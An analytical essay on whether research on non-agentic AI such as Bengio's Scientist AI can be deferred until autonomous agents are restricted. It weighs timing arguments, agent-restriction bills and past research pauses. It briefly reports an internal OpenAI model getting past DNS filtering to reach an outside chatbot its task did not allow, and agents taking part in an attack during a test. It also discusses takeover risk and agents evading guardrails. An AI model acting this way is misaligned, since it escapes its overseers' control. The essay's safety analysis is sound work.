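# Whether research on non-agentic AI can wait until autonomous agents are restricted

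## Non-agentic AI, agent restrictions, and research as a hedge

Non-agentic AI predicts, explains or answers questions without having goals of its own or acting on the world. An autonomous agent pursues a goal over many steps and acts in the world with little human direction. The leading AI companies are building agents, while a much smaller group of researchers works on non-agentic AI. One argument for funding these researchers is that governments or companies may some day restrict agents, and people will then want an alternative. On this argument the research is a hedge, because it is funded before anyone knows whether agents will be restricted and pays off mainly if they are. The dispute is over when the funding has to begin.

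### One task, done two ways

Suppose a company finds a security flaw in one of its servers, and any of three patches might fix it. The company tells an autonomous agent to fix the flaw. Without anyone approving the steps along the way, the agent reads the logs, picks a patch, installs it, finds that a payment service has stopped, reverses the change, tries the next patch and reports when the flaw is gone.

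A non-agentic system instead answers a question about each patch. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give a nearly identical example in which a predictor estimates how likely a patch is to repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or add a new weakness. A person can read those estimates and install the patch. In Lu and Bengio's arrangement, an agent proposes the patch, and ordinary software compares the predictor's estimates with safety thresholds before letting the agent proceed. The predictor does the same work either way, which affects how much the research is worth.

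*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines agency more exactly, using three properties that are each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent. Intelligence is knowledge plus the ability to reason with it. Goal-directedness means favouring one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it is designed to rank winning above losing. A classifier that only fits the probabilities in its data is not, though it acquires a preference if its designers give one class double weight. Bengio and colleagues claim that the dangers they fear from agents require all three properties together. Their design keeps the intelligence, removes the goals, and limits the affordances to outputting probabilities.

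A non-agentic system can be turned into an agent more easily than the definition suggests. Someone could ask it what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, feed the result back in and ask again. Bengio and colleagues concede that this loop amounts to an agent. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) go further and count any question-answering system that interacts with a lasting world as a weak agent whose actions are text. They point out that if such a system aimed to minimise its future errors, it would have an incentive to make the world, or its users, more predictable. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues propose fixing the training objective in advance over a static dataset, so that the effects of a prediction on the world never feed back into training.

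The timing of the research doesn't depend on whether that answer succeeds, which is a question about safety. The timing argument only requires that a rule against agents could leave a question-answering system legal to use. A rule could do that, but because of the loop, it would have to cover the software around a model as well as the model itself.

### Scientist AI

The best-developed proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, from a 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues. It has two parts. A world model takes in observations and generates theories that would explain them, expressed as statements about causes and effects. An inference machine takes a question and returns the probability of an answer, given those theories.

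Both parts follow Bayesian probability. Each theory gets a weight that depends on how well it predicts the data and how briefly someone could write it down:

weight of a theory ∝ (probability of the data if the theory is true) × 2^(−length in bits)

Ten extra bits of length therefore divide a theory's starting weight by 1,024. To answer a question, the inference machine averages over the theories:

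probability of the answer = sum over all theories of (weight of the theory) × (probability of the answer if the theory is true)

where the weights add up to one.

Averaging over theories protects against overconfidence, as the patch example shows with invented numbers. Two theories fit the server's logs. On the first, with weight 0.8, the payment service does not depend on the code that the patch changes, and the chance of an outage is 2%. On the second, with weight 0.2, it does depend on that code, and the chance is 60%. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.136, or about 14%. A system that used only the likelier theory would have answered 2%, and an operator with a 5% limit would have applied the patch. Bengio and colleagues regard this protection as a main safety advantage of the method. Nobody can compute the full sum over theories for a realistic question, so a neural network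 has to learn to approximate it. As of early 2025, researchers had tried the relevant techniques only on narrow subjects with short theories.

Scientist AI also differs from today's chatbots in how it learns from text. Developers train language models to continue human writing, so the models learn to imitate people, including people who lie. Scientist AI is supposed to treat the same writing as evidence about the writer. If a company states that its product is safe, Lu and Bengio explain, the training data records that the company made the statement, and the predictor has to estimate whether the product is safe. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the system to a psychologist, who can study sociopaths without behaving like them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the design that keeps this idea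 and adds a formal safety argument.

The 2025 paper names three uses, and two of them matter most here. One is scientific research. The system proposes competing theories and then suggests the experiments whose results would do most to tell them apart; people run the experiments and add the results to the data. No step in that cycle needs an AI that pursues a goal, so the system could replace agents in at least part of research. The other is as a guardrail on agents. Before an agent's action takes effect, the system estimates the probability that it will cause harm, and software blocks the action if the estimate passes a threshold. (The remaining use, helping people find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, is a special case of research.)

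Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the most-cited researcher in AI, launched LawZero in Montréal on 3 June 2025 to build the design. At launch, LawZero said that it had over 15 researchers on its technical staff and that it was a nonprofit to insulate it from market and government pressures (LawZero, 2025). It started with US$30 million from donors including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (The Star, *AI pioneer launches research group to help build safer agents*, 2025). The governments of Canada and Germany have since committed C$300 million.

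### Which future the hedge pays in

An agent restriction is any limit on training, using or releasing autonomous agents, whether a company adopts it voluntarily or a legislature imposes it on everyone. Genewein and colleagues, who work at one of the companies that such a limit would bind, say that deliberate slowdown in response to accidents or public backlash could plausibly affect the pace of AI. Accidents have already begun to happen. Lu and Bengio report that roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

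Nobody knows whether autonomous agents will be restricted, or whether a usable non-agentic alternative will exist if they are. These two uncertainties give four possible cases.

| | Non-agentic alternative ready | No alternative ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents restricted** | Laboratories and companies move part of their work to a system that the restriction allows. The hedge pays here. | Work that relied on agents stops, or goes back to people and older tools, until someone builds a substitute. |
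| **Agents not restricted** | Agents do most of the work. The alternative checks their actions and assists some researchers. | Agents do most of the work, with whatever safeguards their makers supply. |

The hedge helps in the upper left cell, and its value is the difference between that cell and the one to its right. In the lower row, a ready alternative is still useful, mainly as a guardrail, but that benefit doesn't depend on a restriction.

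A little algebra keeps the two apart. Let R be what readiness is worth if agents are restricted (the difference between the cells of the upper row), U what it is worth if they are not (the same difference in the lower row), and p the probability of a restriction. The expected benefit of readiness, before subtracting the cost of the research, is

p × R + (1 − p) × U = U + p × (R − U)

On the right-hand side, U is the value the research has in any case. The hedge value, p × (R − U), is the extra value that comes from the chance of a restriction. If p is 0.2, R is 100 and U is 10, in arbitrary units, the total is 28, of which 18 is hedge value. If U is 40 instead, because guardrails prove very useful, the total rises to 52 but the hedge value falls to 12. So someone could come to value the research more overall but less as a hedge. If U were larger than R, say because a guardrail is worth little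 once hardly anyone runs agents, the research would not be a hedge against restriction.

The deferral objection is that hedging research can wait because, if agents are restricted, there will be enough time to do it later. This objection applies only to the research's value as a hedge. Guardrails for agents that people are running now are useful now, so a funder could accept the objection entirely and still pay for guardrail research this year.

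In practice, developing non-agentic AI as a guardrail for agents is hard to separate from developing it as a replacement for them. Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards, since otherwise the agent might find a way around it. A team that built a guardrail for the strongest agents would therefore have built much of their replacement too. The hedge would then consist of the remaining work, such as training the part that designs experiments and adapting the system to the sciences and industries that would need it if they lost their agents. How much work remains depends on how far guardrail research gets without also being justified as a hedge.

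The table treats its rows and columns as independent, but they may not be. Bengio and colleagues hope that a safe way to get many of AI's benefits would make it easier for countries to agree on regulation, in which case readiness would raise p. The hedge described here also differs somewhat from the one in their paper. They propose running short and long projects in parallel because it is uncertain when AI will become dangerous, whereas the hedge here responds to uncertainty about whether agents will be restricted.

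### Why many expect agents to win anyway

Most observers expect the market, if left alone, to lead to the lower row. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts a tool, which carries out an instruction such as translating a text, with an agent, which pursues an outcome such as higher customer satisfaction. It argues that buyers favour agents because agents spare them from managing every decision. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes the kind of system the industry wants to build. A user tells it to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, and it makes and executes the plan.

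Genewein and colleagues grant that very high intelligence without agency is possible in theory, but they expect the systems with the most impact to be fully autonomous, because human feedback is slow and expensive and every developer has a motive to use less of it. In the patch example, the company that asks a predictor still has to pay someone to read the estimates and install the patch. Bengio and colleagues agree that there is this pressure toward autonomy and add that military competition increases it, which is part of why they want an alternative.

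*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes a different view. It would give specialised tools priority over agents, and it cites Scientist AI with approval. But it argues for what society ought to build, and gives little reason to think that customers will choose such tools unprompted. Its best evidence is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and has sped up biology without being an agent. AlphaFold also shows that the upper right cell is not empty, because a world that restricted agents tomorrow would already have good narrow predictors, but not a general one.

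The economic pressure has opposing effects on the case for the hedge. It probably lowers p, because an industry that earns its money from agents will resist limits on them. It raises R, because the more work depends on agents, the more a restriction harms anyone without a substitute. It also makes companies unlikely to build the general alternative voluntarily, so someone with other motives has to pay for it, either now or after a restriction.

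According to the deferral objection, research on non-agentic AI should wait until autonomous agents are restricted, because a world that restricts agents would also move more slowly, leaving enough time to start the research then. On this view, starting earlier adds little, and it has no value as a hedge if the restriction never comes.

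## The case for waiting, premise by premise

Written out as an argument, the deferral objection has four premises.

1. Restricting autonomous agents slows AI progress.
2. The time gained is longer than the lead time of a non-agentic alternative, meaning the time from a serious start on the research to a system that people can use.
3. Research that begins late loses nothing important by its late start.
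4. Money and people kept out of this research now do more good elsewhere, above all in worlds without restrictions, where time is short.

If all four hold, research that serves mainly as a hedge should wait until governments or companies restrict agents.

Nobody appears to have published the objection in this form, so the premises are a reconstruction. They draw on writing about when to do other work on AI risk, where similar reasoning is common. The closest published argument is in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), which sorts futures by how much political will there is to prevent an AI takeover. With strong international cooperation, researchers get about ten years for safety work. If the US government secures the time, they get one to three years. If they have only the leading AI company's head start, they get two to nine months. In a still worse case, a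 small team inside a company does what it can with little support. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7% in the most cooperative future and 75% where almost nobody makes an effort. He concludes that people should mainly prepare for the futures in which one company, or one small team, has to handle the risk. The deferral objection similarly puts off work meant for futures with plenty of time, though Greenblatt isn't writing about non-agentic AI.

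### Why the conclusion needs all four

Suppose governments restrict autonomous agents in January 2030, just before the systems they fear would have arrived. The restriction delays those systems by six years, and a non-agentic alternative takes four years to build. Researchers who start on the day of the restriction finish in January 2034, two years before the delayed systems arrive.

If the restriction delayed nothing, because developers elsewhere carried on, premise 1 would be false and the researchers would have no time at all. If it delayed the feared systems by three years, premise 1 would be true but premise 2 would be false, and the alternative would arrive a year late. (Strictly speaking, premise 2 already implies premise 1. They are worth separating because the size of a slowdown and the length of a research programme are different facts, which take different evidence to establish.)

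Premise 3 covers losses that occur even if the researchers meet their deadline. From 2030 to 2034, companies would have no substitute, and officials would be writing rules about a technology that nobody could yet show them. If those four years matter enough, an earlier start was worthwhile, even though six years was enough time to finish.

Only premise 4 gives a reason to wait. The other premises show at most that waiting is harmless, and if waiting also has no benefit, a funder might as well fund the research now.

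In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discusses *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which AI develops more slowly than in this timetable. The United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of safety work. A decade would leave time for a long research programme. But in the same scenario only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, so AI systems evidently do most of the work people used to do, and many of those systems are presumably autonomous agents. An agreement can therefore allow a lot of time for research without creating much demand for a substitute for agents. Premises 1 and 2 have to be true of the restrictions that do create that demand.

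### Two other objections to the hedge

People often reject the hedge for other reasons. Some expect that no government or company will ever seriously restrict agents, so they set p, the probability of a restriction, close to zero in the formula for hedge value, p × (R − U). Others think that non-agentic AI will fail. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, for example, raises the concerns that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as an agent and that the proposed method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. Someone persuaded by these concerns sets R, the value of having the alternative ready, close to zero.

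Someone who argues for waiting can accept that a restriction on autonomous agents is likely and that non-agentic AI would be valuable. They claim only that people can develop it later with little loss. They therefore expect to pay for the research eventually, perhaps heavily, whereas someone who thinks the design is hopeless would refuse even after a restriction. A new bill in a legislature should persuade someone who expects no restriction, and a successful experiment should persuade someone who doubts the design. Neither gives the person who argues for waiting a reason to start now, unless it changes how long the research would take or how much time there would be for it.

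Doubt about the design, however, weakens the case for deferral, because a plan to build the alternative after a restriction depends on the design working. If researchers don't discover until 2032 that it doesn't work, they will have used two of their six years and will have to start over with another approach. A cheap early test is therefore worth more to a funder who is less sure that Scientist AI can work.

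### How early work goes to waste

The best general argument for waiting is that people who start early often do the wrong work, a problem the philosopher Toby Ord calls nearsightedness. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), he imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe. She may learn afterwards that AI was not the main danger, that she chose an unimportant part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway, or that regulation mattered more. If she had waited, she could have chosen more useful work. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, partly because later researchers have better tools.

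Building non-agentic AI now, as a hedge against restrictions on agents, could prove wasteful or unnecessary. The restriction may never come, or it may rule out the design, for example by capping the computing power used to train any system. Guardrail research may produce most of the alternative without funding from people who want a hedge. Researchers who start after the restriction will know what is allowed and can design their systems to comply.

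Ord was looking much further ahead, though, since expert surveys at the time put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. Companies already sell autonomous agents, and a restriction could plausibly come within a few years, a much easier period to forecast. A discount of nine-tenths therefore looks too steep here, although nobody has measured the right one.

Ord weighs nearsightedness against four considerations that can favour an early start. One is course setting, which means finding out that an effort is misdirected and correcting it, and this is worth more the sooner it happens. For Scientist AI, the obvious example is testing whether neural networks can approximate the sum over theories on a broad subject. Funders would learn from this test whether there is anything to defer. It would also cost far less than building the whole system, so someone who favours waiting could fund it without giving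 up much.

Self-improvement covers lasting gains in what a person or organisation can do, such as a degree, political influence or better management. The earlier someone acquires a skill, the longer they can use it. This favours training researchers now, but it doesn't determine which field they should train in. Ord prefers general-purpose resources because people can redirect them when they find out what matters. A good machine-learning researcher who spends the next three years on agents could move to non-agentic AI later and would need to learn only what is specific to that field.

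Early work can help a field grow, so an hour spent now can produce more hours later. Ord notes that money in a bank or the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, so a funder who waits gains a little. But a research community can grow much faster than that while it is small, and he suggests that one extra hour of early recruiting could well yield a hundred hours of later work. He also warns that a movement that grows too quickly may change its core values or collapse. A crash programme after a restriction would run that risk, because it would have to recruit most of its people at once.

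Serial depth, the last of the four, is the number of stages that must be done one after another. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many builders there are. If research on a non-agentic alternative has many such stages, extra money after a restriction will not shorten it much, and premise 2 may fail. Ord was less certain of this consideration than of the others, and the examples he knew from business implied starting only a couple of years ahead. If the same is true of non-agentic AI, even a modest slowdown would give the research enough time.

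So nearsightedness clearly favours waiting, growth favours it only for idle money, and the rest favour an earlier start by amounts that depend on the research. Ord advised spending the following decade mostly on general preparation and leaving most work on specific risks for later, which is fairly close to what a deferrer recommends. But he wrote that some specialist research has to come early to show whether a risk is credible, win academic respect for the subject, and give supporters something concrete to fund.

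### Where a year of work does the most good

The best support for premise 4, that the same people and money do more good elsewhere, is a reply to Ord. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that, other things being equal, people should work on a risk earlier rather than later, and that they should prefer to work on risks that might come soon. If a danger arrives early, only people working today can have helped, so each of them supplies a larger share of the total effort than if it arrives late, after many others have had time to work on it.

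His first model compares two such cases. Up to a constant,

value of an extra unit of work = (probability of facing the problem) × (relevance of work done now) ÷ (total work done before a solution is needed)

The division follows from Cotton-Barratt's assumption that returns diminish logarithmically, so that going from 10 to 20 researcher-years raises the chance of success as much as going from 100 to 200. He collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, comparing AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. By the median estimates, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra year of work was worth about three times as much if aimed at early arrival,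 even though that was less likely. The estimates varied widely (from 1.4 to 30 for the ratio of total work), and he warned that replacing one person's figures with another's could reverse the answer.

A deferrer can compare the world where agents are unrestricted to one where AI comes soon, and the world where they are restricted to one where AI comes later. The restricted world has more time, so more people will eventually work on its problems, and an extra year of work today adds less. On this reading, Cotton-Barratt's preference for problems that come soon favours deferral, even though his preference for early work seems to oppose it. People should still work early, but on making agents safe in the world where nobody restricts them.

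This borrowing depends on when people in a restricted world need the alternative, because the model counts only work done before a solution is needed. The extra years all count if people need it by the time the restriction stops holding back dangerous systems, but none count if they need it when laboratories first lose their agents. In the second case, a restriction that comes in 2028 is itself a problem that only people working today can help with, so Cotton-Barratt's argument supports starting on the hedge now. Deferrers therefore have to show that a gap at the start of a restriction does little harm, which is premise 3 again.

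In his second model, present work attracts future work, so a field that is 1% larger today stays 1% larger. An extra unit of work therefore counts for more on a problem that has received less work so far. By the median estimate, the later problem had received three times as much work as the sooner one, but the sooner one was only 0.22 times as likely. Multiplying the sooner problem's relative likelihood by its threefold advantage gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem is about 1.5 times as valuable. For the hedge, accounting for past work favours non-agentic AI, because the field is much smaller than research on making agents safe and a given grant enlarges it by a bigger percentage. But this holds only if existing researchers attract new ones. If a restriction would bring in thousands of researchers regardless of the field's earlier size, the early growth adds little.

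Cotton-Barratt also observes that people tend to do too little work on any hedge, because few want to spend twenty years on something that will probably look like a mistake. When an event with a 1% chance doesn't happen, people usually look back and think the chance was practically zero. Anyone who builds a substitute for agents will face the same embarrassment if nobody restricts agents. Some of the appeal of waiting may come from wanting to avoid that embarrassment, and a funder should discount it accordingly.

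Premise 4 also depends on whether money or people are held back. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its publisher calls a rough research note, compares the value of preparing for fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. If it comes by 2027, safety work will probably be short of talent rather than funds, because projects won't have time to hire and train the people needed to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately should concentrate on the shortest timelines, while funders do more good by preparing for somewhat longer ones. Forethought also warns that postponing all long-timeline work has drawbacks.

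For the hedge, premise 4 is therefore stronger for researchers than for money. If agents stay unrestricted, losing an expert from a team that monitors them to the design of Scientist AI is a real loss. A foundation's tenth million may not be missed if the best projects for short timelines are already fully funded. Grants mostly pay for people's time, so a funder has to ask who would take the job. Hiring a statistician who would otherwise model insurance claims, for example, takes nothing from work on agents.

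### What people can't make up later

Premise 3 resembles a sceptic's argument that MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The sceptic says that people should work only on aligning superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence could then solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree in some cases. For instance, if AI will soon speed up drug discovery, searching for drug candidates by hand today has little lasting value, because AI will soon surpass the results.

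They give several conditions under which waiting fails. A problem may arise before the help is available. An opportunity may close early, as when countries set norms on autonomous weapons that then last for decades. Some work, such as negotiating treaties and training people, takes years no matter how intelligent the help is. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but once one has won, it has no reason to share.

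Much of this carries over to non-agentic AI. The delay from training people applies most clearly, since Scientist AI needs people who understand both Bayesian inference and large neural networks. The point about bargains may apply to AI companies, which could agree to fund a shared alternative before they know which of them a restriction would hurt most. After a restriction, the companies that lost least would have little reason to contribute.

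The drug example, by contrast, is a poor analogy. Waiting is attractive there because AI will soon be able to do the research better. People who defer research on non-agentic AI are waiting for AI development to slow down, and a rule that limits agents would probably also limit some of the systems that could have done the research for them. They would still have any tools that were built before the rule and remained legal under it. But they can't count on the same technology being slowed a lot and also speeding up their own work a lot.

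In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for the research organisation Forethought, Ord puts his median date for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He advises people not to wait for this uncertainty to resolve, because it probably won't until the events are happening, when only crude responses will be left. Someone who favours deferring the research can fairly reply that uncertainty about restrictions resolves when somebody announces one, and that if premises 1 and 2 are true, the announcement will leave years to do the work. Ord's warning applies to the hedge only if those years are too few or the announcement comes too late.

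The essay's discussion of slow projects is a stronger argument against deferral. Ord lists founding a research field, doing foundational research and completing a PhD among the things that produce results only after a number of years, and non-agentic AI needs all of them. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. If non-agentic AI took ten years to develop in the same way, that would use up the entire slowdown in even the most generous scenarios. Ord also argues that it is not too late for slow work. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a five-year project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

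### Three ways to wait

People who agree that the research can wait may still disagree about how much of it can, and about what should end the wait.

| Form of deferral | What happens before a restriction | When the main work starts | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deferral | No research for the sake of the hedge | When the restriction takes effect | All four premises, for the whole programme |
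| Seeding | The slow, cheap part: testing the design, training a few people, preparing data | When the restriction takes effect | The expensive part goes quickly once the slow part exists |
| Deferral until a trigger | Nothing, or seeding | When a stated event occurs, such as a bill passing a committee | The event comes early enough, and the funder acts on it |

Full deferral is the simplest of these and the hardest to defend, because it needs premise 3 to hold for every part of the work, including training people and first testing the design. Seeding requires the premise only for the large computing bills and large staff that come after the slow early work. Ord's exceptions for early specialist research point towards seeding. MacAskill and Moorhouse would mostly leave nanotechnology until later, but even there they want some people to build up expertise now. They also suggest gathering specialised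 data early so that AI can help with a problem sooner. For Scientist AI, that could mean converting text into records of who claimed what, which has to happen before training can begin.

A trigger helps only if it comes well before the restriction. An ordinary bill spends months or years in public view, but an emergency order after an accident may come without notice, and then a trigger works no better than full deferral. An early trigger will sometimes go off when no restriction follows, and the funder has to accept paying for those false alarms. Writing the event down and setting the money aside in advance helps. Otherwise the people in charge can always decide that a bill is not serious enough, and the embarrassment Cotton-Barratt describes gives them a motive to do so.

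The world can no longer fully defer this research, because LawZero already has staff and government money. In practice, the objection now applies to the next funder, who could leave the early work to the existing teams and hold back further money until a restriction appears close. Whether the funder should do so depends mostly on how much of the research's lead time those teams can get through at their current size.

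## Whether agent restrictions slow AI progress, and for how long

According to premise 1 of the deferral objection, restricting autonomous agents slows AI progress. How far this is true depends on what a government or company restricts. A rule can apply when developers train a system, when they use it themselves or when they sell it, and they can carry on with whatever the rule leaves out. The table compares five kinds of restriction. (A base model is one that has learned to predict text and that its developer hasn't yet turned into a chatbot or an agent. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training.)

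| Restriction | What slows | What continues | Does it catch non-agentic research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on public release | Sales of new agents, and later the training those sales would have paid for | Training, and the use of unreleased agents inside the company | Not the research itself, though a rule for all large models would hold up the finished system |
| Limits on tool use or internet access | Work that agents do on live websites and servers | Base models, training on stored copies of the web, question answering | Hardly, because the system doesn't act |
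| Limits on agents doing AI research inside laboratories | Coding and experiments at the leading companies | Research by people, larger training runs, agents sold for other work | Yes, if its researchers rely on agents |
| Limits on training above a compute threshold | New large models of every design | Smaller models, better algorithms, agents already on sale, developers abroad | Yes, once it needs a large model |
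| International limits | Any of the above, in every country that joins | Countries that stay out, secret projects | Depends on what the countries agree to limit |

These restrictions also differ in how soon they would create demand for a substitute for agents. If a government took agents off the market, businesses using them would want an alternative at once, while AI companies would continue training stronger agents for themselves. A cap on training would delay the next generation of agents but leave current ones in use, so few customers would look for a substitute. Deferring research on non-agentic AI is therefore harder to justify if agents are taken off the market, because businesses would need the alternative immediately and researchers would gain hardly any time to build it.

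### Limits that leave training alone

A limit on releasing AI systems can leave developers free to use them internally. S. 2938, a US Senate bill from 2025, applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to CongressDocket, a site that summarises bills. The text on Congress.wiki defines deploying a system as releasing it, selling it or otherwise giving people access to it outside the developer's custody. This would include publishing a model for anyone to download, but not running thousands of copies inside the company to write code for the next model. A developer that couldn't deploy would lose revenue, which would eventually limit how much computing power it could buy, but in the meantime it could still use its best agents for its own research.

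A limit on internet access may slow development even less. OpenAI imposed one on itself in the autumn of 2026, after an incident that Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) describes based on the company's report. On 20 September, an internal model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It got past weak filtering of DNS, the system that turns web names into addresses, and consulted an outside chatbot, which its task didn't allow. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but didn't, and the run continued for about two and a half hours.

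OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, tightened its security, and resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. It now trains them on web pages stored offline. Introducing this lasting restriction delayed training by about 11 days. OpenAI may find that models trained this way are worse at using the live web, but it evidently didn't consider that serious enough to keep waiting. The new limits cover only its research environments, which are separate from the ones its customers use, so the agents on sale were unaffected.

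### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A limit on training could slow AI much more, and a bill in Congress would impose one. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version (H.R. 10538) the next day. Both versions are in committee. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

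The bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that the pause in the House version covers any system trained with at least 10^25 operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one they had not already released. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had made the required safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before deploying it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

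The threshold measures how much computation a developer uses, regardless of what the system does. The sponsors' press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, lists no exception for systems that only answer questions. So the pause would apparently cover a large non-agentic model as well as an agent.

Some arithmetic shows how soon a project like Scientist AI might reach the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text would need

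6 × (100 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25 operations

If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a thousand of them would finish the run in about 290 days for roughly $14 million. LawZero could probably afford this. It could test the method on smaller models below the threshold, but a guardrail that matched the strongest agents would probably need a model trained with well over 10^25 operations.

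The pause also forbids fine-tuning, so a team couldn't save money by adapting someone else's large model. Nor could a team deploy a system it had finished but not released. Under this bill, a non-agentic alternative would therefore be available during the pause only if someone had released it beforehand. If a funder waited for the bill to pass, small experiments and theory would still be legal, but large training runs would have to wait for the new department.

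The permanent ban could be worse for Scientist AI than the pause. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's short summary of their bill, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition doesn't mention goals or autonomy, so the ban would seem to cover a fully successful Scientist AI. The summary also covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A regulator might apply this to a strong question-answering system, since a user could turn it into an agent.

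The bill would also ban what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include an AI's ability to deceive people, modify its own functions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Bengio's team wants a system that can't do the first two. But a system with enough knowledge of chemistry to find new medicines could probably also help design a chemical weapon, whether or not it has goals.

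Legislators could write the definition differently. According to CongressDocket's summary, the definition of superintelligence in S. 2938 includes superhuman cognitive performance, long-term autonomous operation and the potential to self-modify. If a system had to meet all of these conditions, a predictor that never acted on its own would fall outside the definition. Casar has said that his bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs, so he might accept an exception for scientific tools.

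The length of the pause is hard to predict because the bill ties its end to an event instead of a date. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gives some idea of how long a new American regulator can take. Congress created it in July 2010, it opened a year later, and it issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013, two and a half years after the law. A department that had to write the first rules for advanced AI could easily take as long. Because the department must also be fully staffed before the pause ends, an administration could shorten the pause by hiring quickly or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

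### How long past pauses lasted

Past pauses vary in length from days to years. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for successful behaviour) for two weeks. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. The table also includes OpenAI's September pause, Anthropic's plans from late November, and three older cases.

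| Pause | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November 2026 | Training, with a separate trial waiting period | Six weeks for the delay, 14 days for the waiting period |
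| Italy's order against ChatGPT, 2023 | Access to ChatGPT in Italy | Four weeks |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms | Seven months |
| US gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Federal money for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Three years and two months |

Reports disagree about the date of the incident that led OpenAI to pause training in September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, but OpenAI's own report gives 20 September. Only the later date fits OpenAI's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

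The short pauses ended when a company fixed a particular problem. OpenAI patched its systems and resumed training. Italy's data protection authority had objected to how ChatGPT handled personal data, and OpenAI restored the service there after giving users more information about its data practices and adding an age check. The two long pauses lasted until there were new rules. Biologists stopped certain recombinant DNA experiments in July 1974 and agreed at the Asilomar conference in February 1975 on conditions for resuming them, although formal guidelines for federally funded work took until June 1976. The US government stopped funding the virus experiments in October 2014 and lifted the pause in December 2017, when it had a procedure for reviewing such projects.

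Like the biological pauses, the Act's pause would last until someone had written rules, so those cases are probably a better guide to its length than the AI companies' pauses. They suggest it would last between several months and a few years. But this estimate is weak because it rests on only two cases and leaves out pauses that never ended, such as many countries' bans on human reproductive cloning.

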